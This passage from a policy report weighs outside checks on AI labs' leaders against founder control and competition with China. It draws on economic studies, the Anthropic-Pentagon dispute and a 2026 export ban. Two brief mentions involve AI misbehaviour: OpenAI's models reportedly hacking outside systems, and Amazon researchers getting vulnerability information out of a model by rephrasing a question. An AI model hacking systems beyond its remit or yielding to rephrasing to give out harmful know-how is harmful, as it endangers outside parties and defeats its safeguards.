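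The trust was slow to gain its majority on Anthropic's board. TIME had reported that it would choose three of five directors by November 2024, but months after that date Anthropic's website listed only four directors. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control*, dates the majority to April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The trust lost its majority less than seven weeks later, when one of the directors it had chosen resigned in May.

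Anthropic did strengthen the trust in another way. An update on April 29 lets the trustees request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, and it requires Anthropic to brief them regularly, according to the version history published by Anthropic (2026). In an update earlier that month, Anthropic stated that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. The trustees should now find it easier to learn about a danger, but the company still decides whether to pause.

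### Labs that never adopted an outside body

New companies are the clearest sign that checks are becoming less common. xAI, DeepSeek, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines all started in 2023 or later, and none has disclosed an outside body that can overrule its leader.

OpenAI's crisis may have encouraged Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati to keep control of their own labs. Sutskever had helped fire Sam Altman and Murati had briefly replaced him, so both knew how badly a dispute with a board could end. But Elon Musk and Liang Wenfeng had their own fortunes and businesses, and would probably have kept control anyway. A young lab can also add a check later, as Anthropic did when it set up its trust about two years after its founding.

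### Which labs lead at the end of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI lead several broad tests of publicly available models. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Artificial Analysis ranks Anthropic's model first of 74 on its Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the two models top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance.

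Google's models took the first three places in the Arena ranking for November 16 to 22, which 凤凰网 published. Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

| Lab | Position in November 2026 | Who has control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | First on Artificial Analysis's index, in the top two on Epoch's, seventh on Arena | Trust and founders (hybrid) |
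| OpenAI | First on GDPx, in the top two on Epoch's index | OpenAI Foundation |
| Google | First, second and third on Arena | Page and Brin jointly, through their votes |
| Meta | Fourth on Arena | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Behind Anthropic, by Musk's own account | Musk |

According to the International Business Times UK, Musk said on November 10 that xAI's then-unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

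The gaps on Arena are small. Google's best model scored 1,527 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,503. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Google's model about 53 percent of the time. Arena measures what users like, which may differ from how well a model does difficult work.

Rankings change quickly as well. Google's Gemini 3 beat all its rivals in late 2025, according to Nolan. By August 2026, Google's best available model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese lab on Artificial Analysis's index. Three months later, Google had the top three places on Arena. Page and Brin held a majority of Alphabet's votes throughout, so their control can't explain these changes.

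### Why so few companies prove little

The success of Anthropic and OpenAI shows that having a trust or foundation doesn't always make a lab fail, but not that it helps. If two of six leading labs had such outside bodies and governance had no effect on quality, those two would still take the top two places by chance one time in 15. People can also choose among several rankings, which makes it easier to find one that supports their view.

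The two labs aren't independent cases either, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and so both companies benefited from some of the same researchers and ideas. Success may also have made their checks easier to keep, since investors will accept terms from a leading lab that they'd refuse from a struggling one.

How many checks have survived depends on which checks one counts. In late 2023, Anthropic, Inflection and xAI were all public benefit corporations. Inflection has since stopped competing and xAI has dropped the status, but OpenAI's for-profit company has adopted it. If one counts only outside bodies that choose directors, OpenAI and Anthropic had them in 2023 and still do.

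Even that record is compatible with checks disappearing fairly fast. OpenAI's nonprofit has controlled a for-profit company since 2019, and Anthropic's trust dates from 2023, so they have existed for about 11 years combined. If such bodies had a 10 percent chance of disappearing each year, half would be gone within seven years, but the chance of both of these surviving until now would still be 31 percent. At a 20 percent annual risk, it would be 9 percent. These figures count OpenAI's nonprofit as having survived November 2023, when its board kept its legal powers but couldn't enforce its most important decision.

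## Evidence from other industries

Outside AI, economists can compare hundreds or thousands of companies. But most of those companies chose their own structure, so it is hard to tell whether founder control helps a company do well or whether founders keep control because their companies have done well.

### Companies led by their founders

Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, studied 2,327 large American companies between 1992 and 2002. Founders ran 361 of them for at least part of that time. An investor who put equal amounts into every founder-led company, updating the list each July, would have earned 8.3 percent a year more than expected, given movements in the market and the types of stock involved. When he also controlled for industry, the company's age, the chief executive's shareholding and other characteristics, the advantage was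 4.4 percent a year.

Founder-led companies also spent up to 22 percent more on research and development than other companies and up to 38 percent more on capital projects. If founders are more willing to make large, risky investments, that could help an AI lab in a race.

To test whether founders cause success, Fahlenbrach used two facts that affect whether a founder is still in charge but shouldn't directly affect current performance: whether the company had a founder's name when it went public, and whether it was founded before 1940. He still found higher valuations at founder-led companies. Research by Almeida and his co-authors points the same way, because it found that founders tend to step down after good performance, which makes the remaining founder-led companies look worse than they otherwise would. But *Til Death Do Us Part* (Fitzgerald, 2022) lists several studies in which founders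 harmed performance, so economists still disagree.

A founder who leads a company doesn't necessarily control it. The median founder in Fahlenbrach's data owned 6.7 percent of the company's stock, and fewer than one in seven owned more than a quarter. Some may have held shares with extra votes, but many worked for boards that could dismiss them. His results are therefore as relevant to Sam Altman, a co-founder who answers to a board, as to Mark Zuckerberg.

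### Founders with extra votes

Companies with multi-class shares are a closer match for founder-controlled labs. In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) measured returns on 9,253 American listings from 1980 to 2024. He assumed that an investor bought each stock at the end of its first trading day and held it for up to three years. He then compared the return with that of an established company of similar size and ratio of market value to book value.

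| Type of company | Number of listings | Three-year return compared with similar companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology, multi-class | 309 | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | −2.4 points |
| Other industries, multi-class | 615 | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, single-class | 5,304 | −13.8 points |

Returns were 21 points higher at multi-class technology companies than at single-class ones, while in other industries the gap was under two points. The technology result depends heavily on recent years, because nearly half of the 309 companies went public between 2015 and 2024, 56 of them in 2021 alone. The returns are also measured from after the first day of trading, so they leave out any benefit of founder control that investors had already paid for.

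Multi-class shares have become more common, even where they bring little visible benefit. Companies with these shares rose from 6 percent of technology listings in 1999 to 48 percent in 2025. In other industries, they rose from 12 percent of listings in 2020 to 37 percent in 2025. The increase may have come from founders gaining bargaining power or copying Google and Facebook.

Any advantage seems to fade. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) matched 563 multi-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with single-class companies in the same industry that had similar size and profitability and listed within two years of them. It compared their Tobin's Q, roughly the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts.

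At the end of the year of listing, the multi-class companies had an average Q of 3.20, 14 percent higher than the others' 2.81. The premium was gone after about five years, and after seven to nine years the multi-class companies had lower valuations than their matches. Michaely and a co-author found a similar pattern in data they assembled on 900 multi-class companies from 1971 to 2015.

The early premium was largest at companies with relatively young founders in senior posts. Cremers and colleagues suggest that extra votes protect a talented founder's plans at first, but that founders later sell stock while keeping control, so they lose less money from their own mistakes. Companies where the gap between voting power and ownership widened lost more value. Only about a fifth of multi-class companies gave up the arrangement within ten years of listing.

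The paper also offers a less flattering explanation for the premium. Investors may be so eager to buy into some companies that the founders can insist on extra votes. In that case, the high valuation led to founder control and would have faded anyway.

### Companies owned by foundations

Foundations control many large companies in northern Europe, including Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg in Denmark. Usually a founder irrevocably gives shares to a foundation, which has no owners and must follow its charter. The foundation appoints the company's directors, often together with minority shareholders, and usually wants a say in strategy and the choice of chief executive. In *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, Thomsen (2018) estimates that such companies account for 5 percent of Danish employment but half of the country's research and development, so strong outside control is compatible with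 expensive research.

Foundation-owned companies are broadly as profitable as other companies. Thomsen found no significant difference in returns between the two groups among Denmark's 300 largest nonfinancial companies from 1982 to 1992. A later comparison of all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012 found that large ones were more profitable than other companies their size, while small ones were less profitable. Kuhn and Thomsen also compared companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar ones that didn't, and found no significant effect on performance.

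Growth is the weak point of foundation-owned companies. In Denmark, they grew 4.8 percent a year between 2000 and 2012, while other companies grew 6.7 percent. At those rates, a foundation-owned company would end the 12 years about 19 percent smaller than a rival that started at the same size. Thomsen attributes part of the gap to foundations' reluctance to borrow for acquisitions or to dilute their control by paying with new shares.

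Shareholders seem to prefer less foundation control, at least in Germany. Thomsen describes a study of 52 announcements there, in which share prices rose when foundations reduced their stakes but did not fall significantly when foundations increased them. Banks, however, give foundation-owned listed companies better loan terms than they give companies controlled by families or institutional investors, according to *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (2024).

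Foundation-owned companies also last longer. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 of them with about 50,000 other Danish companies between 2003 and 2012. It estimated that 30 percent of the foundation-owned companies survive beyond 40 years, against 10 percent of the others.

That comparison is biased in favor of foundations, because a founder typically hands a company to a foundation only after it has succeeded for decades. But the difference persists among companies still operating at age 30. By age 60, 30 percent of the foundation-owned companies and 80 percent of the others had disappeared, which works out to about 1.2 percent and 5.2 percent a year. Some of them had merged with another company, which isn't always a failure.

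Thomsen and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of closures and mergers when they compared foundation-owned companies only with family-owned ones. Having a committed owner may matter more for a company's survival than whether that owner is a family or an outside body. Thomsen and colleagues disclosed in a *Corrigendum* that nine foundations, including those behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, had helped pay for the research under an agreement guaranteeing the researchers' scientific freedom.

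### When competition favors one form of company

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian explained how competition can select companies even if nobody in them knows what works. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. If only one road has gas stations, only the travelers who took it will still be driving after a while, however foolish their reasons.

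A company that covers its costs can continue, even if a different structure would have earned more. Competition therefore reliably removes companies with a worse structure only when that structure turns a profit into a loss, or when investors stop funding all but the fastest-growing companies. Danish foundation-owned companies grow more slowly than others but remain profitable, so competition hasn't removed them.

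The law can also make an ownership structure rare. Foundation-owned companies were apparently not uncommon in the United States until 1969, when Congress limited a private foundation and its close associates to 20 percent of a company's voting stock. A foundation that keeps more can owe a tax of 200 percent of the excess. Their scarcity in the United States is therefore weak evidence about whether such companies can compete.

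Henry Hansmann offered a way to predict which structure will win in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). A company deals with investors, workers, customers and suppliers, and any of these groups could own it. The owners have to supervise managers and agree among themselves, while the other groups risk exploitation by a company they don't control. Competition should favor the structure with the lowest total:

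total cost = cost of ownership to the owners + cost of dealing with the company to everyone else.

Suppose a bank's investors spend $4 million a year supervising it, and its customers lose $5 million a year because they can't fully trust it. Investor ownership then costs $9 million in total. If the customers owned the bank, supervision might cost $6 million because they are so scattered, and raising outside money might cost an extra $1 million. Customer ownership would then be cheaper, at $7 million. But if a regulator cut the customers' losses under investor ownership to $1 million, investor ownership would be cheaper, at $5 million. It would also be cheaper if the bank needed so much outside money that raising it cost customer-owners an extra $4 million instead of $1 million.

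Hansmann's total leaves out effects on people who have no dealings with the company, so competition could eliminate a check that was worth far more to society than it cost.

Inefficient structures also don't always disappear quickly. Hansmann pointed out that American savings banks without owners survived long after regulation had made them less necessary, because nobody had the right to withdraw the capital they had built up. Thomsen reports that similar banks in Norway earned 0.88 percent a year on their assets from 1985 to 2002, compared with 0.32 percent at banks owned by shareholders, mainly because their caution protected them in the banking crisis of 1988 to 1992.

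### Why mutuals and nonprofits converted

British building societies are mutuals, owned by their savers and borrowers. A 1986 law let them become ordinary companies if their members agreed. Between 1989 and 2000, ten societies, including Abbey National, Halifax and Northern Rock, listed on the stock market or sold themselves to banks.

The managers said conversion would help their societies raise capital and compete with banks. Building societies were indeed limited, because they could build up capital mainly by keeping their profits. But Halifax, the largest, already had more capital than it needed and later returned some to its shareholders. Societies that stayed mutual also continued to compete successfully. Nationwide, whose members narrowly rejected conversion in 1998, is still one of Britain's largest mortgage lenders.

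Personal gain explains the timing better. Halifax's members received free shares worth more than £2,000 each on average, and people opened accounts at other societies hoping for similar windfalls. Executives could expect a bank's pay and share options. Nationwide and other societies then made new members promise any windfall to charity, and no large society converted after 2000.

Conversion did not make the societies more durable. By early 2009, none of the ten was still an independent company. Other banks had bought most of them, and the government had nationalized Northern Rock and taken over Bradford & Bingley's mortgages. Northern Rock had grown quickly by borrowing more heavily from financial markets than the law allowed building societies to.

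American nonprofit health insurers also said they needed capital to compete with national rivals. When Blue Cross of California converted to a for-profit company in the 1990s, regulators made it give about $3 billion to charitable foundations. In 2003, Maryland's insurance commissioner blocked the sale of CareFirst to a for-profit insurer and criticized the bonuses its executives would have received. CareFirst is still a nonprofit and one of the region's largest insurers, so it evidently didn't need to convert to survive.

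The need for capital was more pressing at hospitals, where buyers often promised to pay for new buildings and equipment. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that didn't. Profit margins rose 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 points at the others, and the researchers found no difference in how death rates changed. Even so, more than half of America's community hospitals are still nonprofits, decades after for-profit chains began competing with them.

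### How far this applies to AI labs

Most research on foundation ownership covers foundations that want their companies to make money. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) distinguishes nonprofits that own a business to fund their charitable work from those that control one to make it follow a social mission. Novo Nordisk's foundation is the first kind. OpenAI's nonprofit was the second kind before the 2025 restructuring, which Eldar and Ørberg think moved it toward the first. Anthropic's trust fits only the second, because its single share pays nothing.

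In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its foundation wanted to replace much of the board faster than the directors did. The chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's chairman took over. The foundation used its power over the company's leaders to make the company respond to competition more quickly. The good financial record of such foundations is therefore weak evidence of how a company would do under a foundation that would give up profits for safety.

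Eldar and Ørberg see outside investors as the main threat to a nonprofit that controls a company to serve a mission. They note that many of the successful European examples have steady income from famous brands or patented medicines. Thomsen and colleagues similarly think foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their own growth, and they advise against forcing it on all companies. Anthropic, by contrast, can't cover its spending commitments from its current income.

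OpenAI and Anthropic have avoided one cause of the Danish companies' slow growth. A foundation that controls a company through its shareholding may refuse to let the company issue new stock, because that could dilute the foundation's control. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust choose directors through special rights that don't depend on how much stock they own, so both labs can sell shares to investors without weakening those rights.

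If outside control slows an AI lab in some other way, the Danish figures could imply either a tiny handicap or a large one. Foundation-owned companies grew 1.9 percentage points a year more slowly than others, which made their growth rate 28 percent lower. A lab that would otherwise double in size every year would be only 3 percent smaller after three years if its annual growth fell by 1.9 points. If its growth instead fell by 28 percent, from 100 to 72 percent a year, it would be 36 percent smaller. No study of slow-growing industries can show which calculation is closer to the truth.

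The research on multi-class shares applies better to AI labs because it includes many young technology companies. It somewhat supports the view that founder control helps at first, though it measures shareholders' returns, not safety. It also suggests that the benefit could run out before Anthropic's founders have held their special share for ten years. They already hold a far larger portion of the votes than of the company, and the gap will widen as they give away their stock. There are large exceptions to the average, since Alphabet and Meta passed the nine-year mark long ago and are still among the world's most valuable companies.

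Hansmann and Thomsen found in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* that foundation-owned companies performed better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. Their data covered 121 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012). At OpenAI, many of the same people sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company. If the Danish pattern holds for AI, separating the boards might strengthen the foundation's check on management without harming the business.

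The conversions of British building societies suggest that it matters who would profit from removing a check. Once Anthropic's shareholders can vote to abolish the trust, they will have a reason to do so if they think it is holding down the share price, even if the company is thriving. Building societies protected themselves against conversion by sending windfalls to charity, but Anthropic couldn't easily do the same, because its shareholders would gain from a rise in the value of stock they already own.

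## Whether rivalry with China is a reason to loosen checks

Governments care a great deal about which country leads in AI. Many American officials, investors and executives fear that China will overtake the United States, and think this would be worse than the dangers a cautious lab is trying to avoid. If they are right, a check on a lab's leaders could seriously harm the country even if it did the company little harm.

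### The case for moving faster

In a New York Times interview in May 2025, Vice President JD Vance was unsure whether the United States could pause AI development even if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. He said China might carry on and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it. When several chief executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, Leavy (2026) sided with President Trump against them in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

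Dario Amodei accepts part of this argument. He opposes a halt to AI development partly because, as he put it in November, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The strongest argument for loosening checks is that an accident at an American lab would probably be recoverable, while an authoritarian government with far better AI than anyone else might gain a permanent military advantage. Caution in America also wouldn't remove the dangers of advanced AI if a less careful Chinese lab built the same system a few months later. A trust that oversees one company may give this argument too little weight, because it sees the risks of its own lab's models more clearly than the risks of falling behind.

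People who cite rivalry with China mostly object to slower development or to regulation, and seldom mention the trusts and boards that check a lab's leaders. Their argument counts against those checks only if the American lead is small, the checks cause enough delay to threaten it, and China gains from that delay.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to 14 months, and every model that set a new high on Epoch's capabilities index in that period was American.

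Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the strongest outside bodies overseeing their leaders, account for much of the US lead over China that officials want to protect. The best models from Meta and Google trailed Chinese ones at times in 2026.

If AI has been advancing much faster since the summer, as Amodei says, a seven-month gap now represents a larger difference in ability than it used to. Chinese labs could close that gap quickly if their research sped up in the same way.

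### How much of the lead a check could cost

Suppose labs in both countries would otherwise progress at the same rate. If checks reduce the speed of every American lab by a fraction d, the country loses d months of its lead each month, so

time until the lead is gone = lead / d.

| Delay at every American lab | Loss of speed | How long a seven-month lead lasts | How long a four-month lead lasts |
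| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 days added to a 150-day cycle | 1.3% | 44 years | 25 years |
| 1 week added to a 26-week cycle | 3.7% | 16 years | 9 years |
| 14 days added to a 150-day cycle | 8.5% | 7 years | 4 years |

Delays from even the slowest review would take years to use up the lead over China. But this calculation assumes steady progress, and with recursive self-improvement, each delay would use up more of the lead.

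The table also covers only the case where every American lab accepts the delay. If only Anthropic did, the country's lead would depend on the next-best American lab, which is close behind on most rankings. Rivalry with China is therefore a stronger argument against requiring checks at every lab than against a trust that one lab adopts voluntarily.

### Whether China gains what America loses

Chinese labs learn partly from American ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Labs can train models on Claude's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this accusation, but if the accusation is true, slower progress at American labs would also give Chinese labs less to copy.

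If half of China's progress came from following American work, a 3.7 percent slowdown in America would slow China by about 1.9 percent. A seven-month lead would then last about 32 years instead of 16.

A delay in America also does not relieve China's shortage of advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was American bans on chip sales, and that it had never been money.

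### Who controls Chinese labs

The Chinese state can overrule even Liang, who has the final say at DeepSeek. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if their service could influence public opinion. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden test questions, including political ones. These rules in effect require government approval, and American federal law has no equivalent. They exempt research and models that a company doesn't offer to the public, and their main purpose is political control, so they may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

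The state has other ways to influence these companies. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. The press reported in 2025 that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports and that officials had advised AI leaders not to visit the United States.

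State control can slow a lab down. According to the Financial Times, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and the attempt failed. The state can also help labs with money, electricity and data centers. Either way, Chinese labs are subject to outside control, so the United States wouldn't be copying them if it removed the checks on its own labs' leaders.

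### Anthropic's refusal and the government's response

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest case of an American lab putting its own limits ahead of what the government considered a military need. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputed.

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. The government still gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

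That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told officials that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI made possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him three days to agree. He said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, a label Congress created mainly with foreign saboteurs in mind. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, on the grounds that it was essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

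The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave some six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. Yet on March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

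### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticizing them. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Anthropic also could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

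The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the second law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchases. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation two to one.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might alter a product so that it refuses to do something, whatever their motive. Anthropic could do this when it trained each new version of Claude, even without access to the old ones. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and that a supplier openly enforcing its terms was doing neither. She warned that any company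 replacing Anthropic would face the same threat if it refused a demand.

The August ruling cancelled one designation, but the September ruling left the other in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so. Since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases.

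### The export ban of June 2026

The government's second action against Anthropic affected far more customers. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic shut both models down for all customers because it saw no other way to comply, but that its older models stayed available.

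Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had reportedly found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable by rephrasing a question. They took the finding to the White House, according to media reports that Fortune (2026) summarized. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official blamed the ban on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Anthropic called the ban a misunderstanding.

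The government partly lifted the ban in late June. Ruwitch and Simon reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (2026) that OpenAI had by then agreed to let officials screen the users of its own new model. The government lifted the rest of the ban on June 30, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

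The government wanted American labs to move faster, but its ban delayed one of them for 18 days, four days longer than the slowest review in the table above would. Fortune's later article also suggested that the ban could push foreign customers toward local alternatives, which China already has.

### What the disputes cost Anthropic

Most estimates of the damage are forecasts Anthropic's executives made in March while asking a court for help. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales* lists several of these forecasts.

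| Forecast or early report | What is known since |
| --- | --- |
| Immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue | Anthropic has published no separate figure for lost sales |
| Loss of 50 to 100 percent of revenue from defense contractors and similar customers | Judge Lin suspended most of the measures within a month |
| Loss of several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 | Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion |
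| More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the dispute | One partner replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the third-quarter figure from Anthropic's amended prospectus. At that rate, $150 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and even $3 billion is only 4 to 5 percent.

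The export ban came in the second quarter, when Anthropic still made an operating profit of $974 million. It lost $567 million in the third quarter, but Rijo attributes the loss to about $5 billion of short-term computing costs. Its growth also slowed, but weak models and stronger competition could explain that, so neither dispute has had a measurable effect on total sales so far.

The September ruling could still drive customers away. Lawyers at Blank Rome have advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

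The disputes did little to deter investors. After the export ban, the forecasting company FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by May 21, 2027, from about 88 to 78 percent, but Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a price above its planned range. The disputes may even have helped it hire. Semafor reported in June that most of them had strengthened Anthropic's reputation for safety among the engineers it wanted to recruit.

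### Whether the trust or the managers refused

Managers appear to have made the decision. Amodei exchanged contract drafts with Michael for three months, met Hegseth together with Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, and announced the refusal himself. The district court's statement of facts mentions no decision by the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The trustees may have advised Amodei privately, but the trust did not yet control the board in February, so it could not have forced the company to refuse. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation probably made it easier for the directors to accept the loss of revenue, though a founder with a majority of the votes wouldn't have needed that protection.

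Other labs' choices also suggest that governance had little effect on whether a lab accepted the Pentagon's terms. Musk's xAI reportedly accepted them days before Anthropic refused. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI said its agreement included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo to staff as "safety theater". Google, which is run by a hired chief executive, agreed to similar terms in April.

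### Chips may matter more than governance

People who want to stay ahead of China have options besides loosening checks. Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports while seeking an agreement with China, and he says coordinated pacing need not end America's lead. His company would benefit from the restrictions, which also hold back its Chinese competitors.

A rough calculation supports him. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, halving Chinese labs' computing power would slow them by 29 percent. That is nearly eight times the slowdown an American lab would face from adding a week to a 26-week cycle. The true relationship between computing power and research speed is uncertain, and Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or make their own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company loses sales because of the restrictions,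 argues that they encourage China to build a rival chip industry.

The US government hasn't always prioritized keeping its AI lead over China in its chip policy. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue.

### The security risk of a leader nobody can overrule

Hegseth complained that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. His complaint applies even more strongly to a founder-controlled lab, where nobody inside the company can correct the executive. In 2022, Ukraine asked Musk to extend SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service to the waters near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. He refused because he feared escalation, and he did not need anyone else's approval.

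When one person controls a lab, a foreign government can also influence the lab by pressuring that person. Musk's car company, Tesla, has a large factory in Shanghai, which may give China leverage over him. There is no public evidence that China has used this leverage to influence xAI. A board could resist such pressure on a chief executive, but only if it learned of the pressure in time.

A lab that neglected security to save time could also make its models easier to steal. Removing a one-week delay from a 26-week cycle would add about 0.44 months to the American lead each year. If thieves could erase a seven-month lead by stealing the best model, removing the delay would do more harm than good once it raised the annual chance of theft by more than about 6 percentage points.

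But an outside body doesn't guarantee good security. OpenAI's executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report summarized in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company at the time.

### Cooperation between Washington and Beijing

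The US and Chinese governments have begun to treat AI accidents as a shared problem. In September 2026, during a state visit, the White House announced steps toward a hotline that the two governments would use to report AI incidents to each other, which Amodei welcomed. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

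Neither agreement limits how fast labs work. China dismissed the American executives' call for a slower pace as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A hotline could help both countries contain an accident, but it wouldn't let American officials verify that Chinese labs had slowed down too.

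## Laws and agreements that would require checks at every lab

An agreement with China would be hard to verify, but Congress could bind every lab in the United States through a mandate, a law requiring all developers of a given kind to have certain checks. Supporters of a mandate think it would solve the main problem with voluntary checks, which is that they burden only the labs that accept them.

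### Why a rule for everyone might help

In the earlier example from the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a check raises a team's safety level from 0.5 to 0.6. A team gains only if it wins and its AI works, so its expected gain is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety level.

| Who has the check | First team's chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Value the first team expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
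| Neither team | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| First team only | 40% | 46% | 0.24 |
| Both teams | 50% | 40% | 0.30 |

The first team loses slightly if it accepts the check alone, but both teams gain if the law imposes it on both. Similarly, only relative speed matters in the contest formula, so a rule that slows two equal labs by 10 percent leaves each with an even chance of winning.

This argument is weaker if checks put a lab at little disadvantage, as the record on fundraising and releases suggests. But a mandate could still be useful. Musk and Zuckerberg have little reason to give up power voluntarily, even if doing so wouldn't hurt their companies, and much of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the company.

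The penalty also has to be large enough. Breaking the rule stops being profitable only when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

If skipping a review is worth $200 million to a lab and regulators would catch it half the time, the penalty has to exceed $400 million to deter the lab.

### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic did alone

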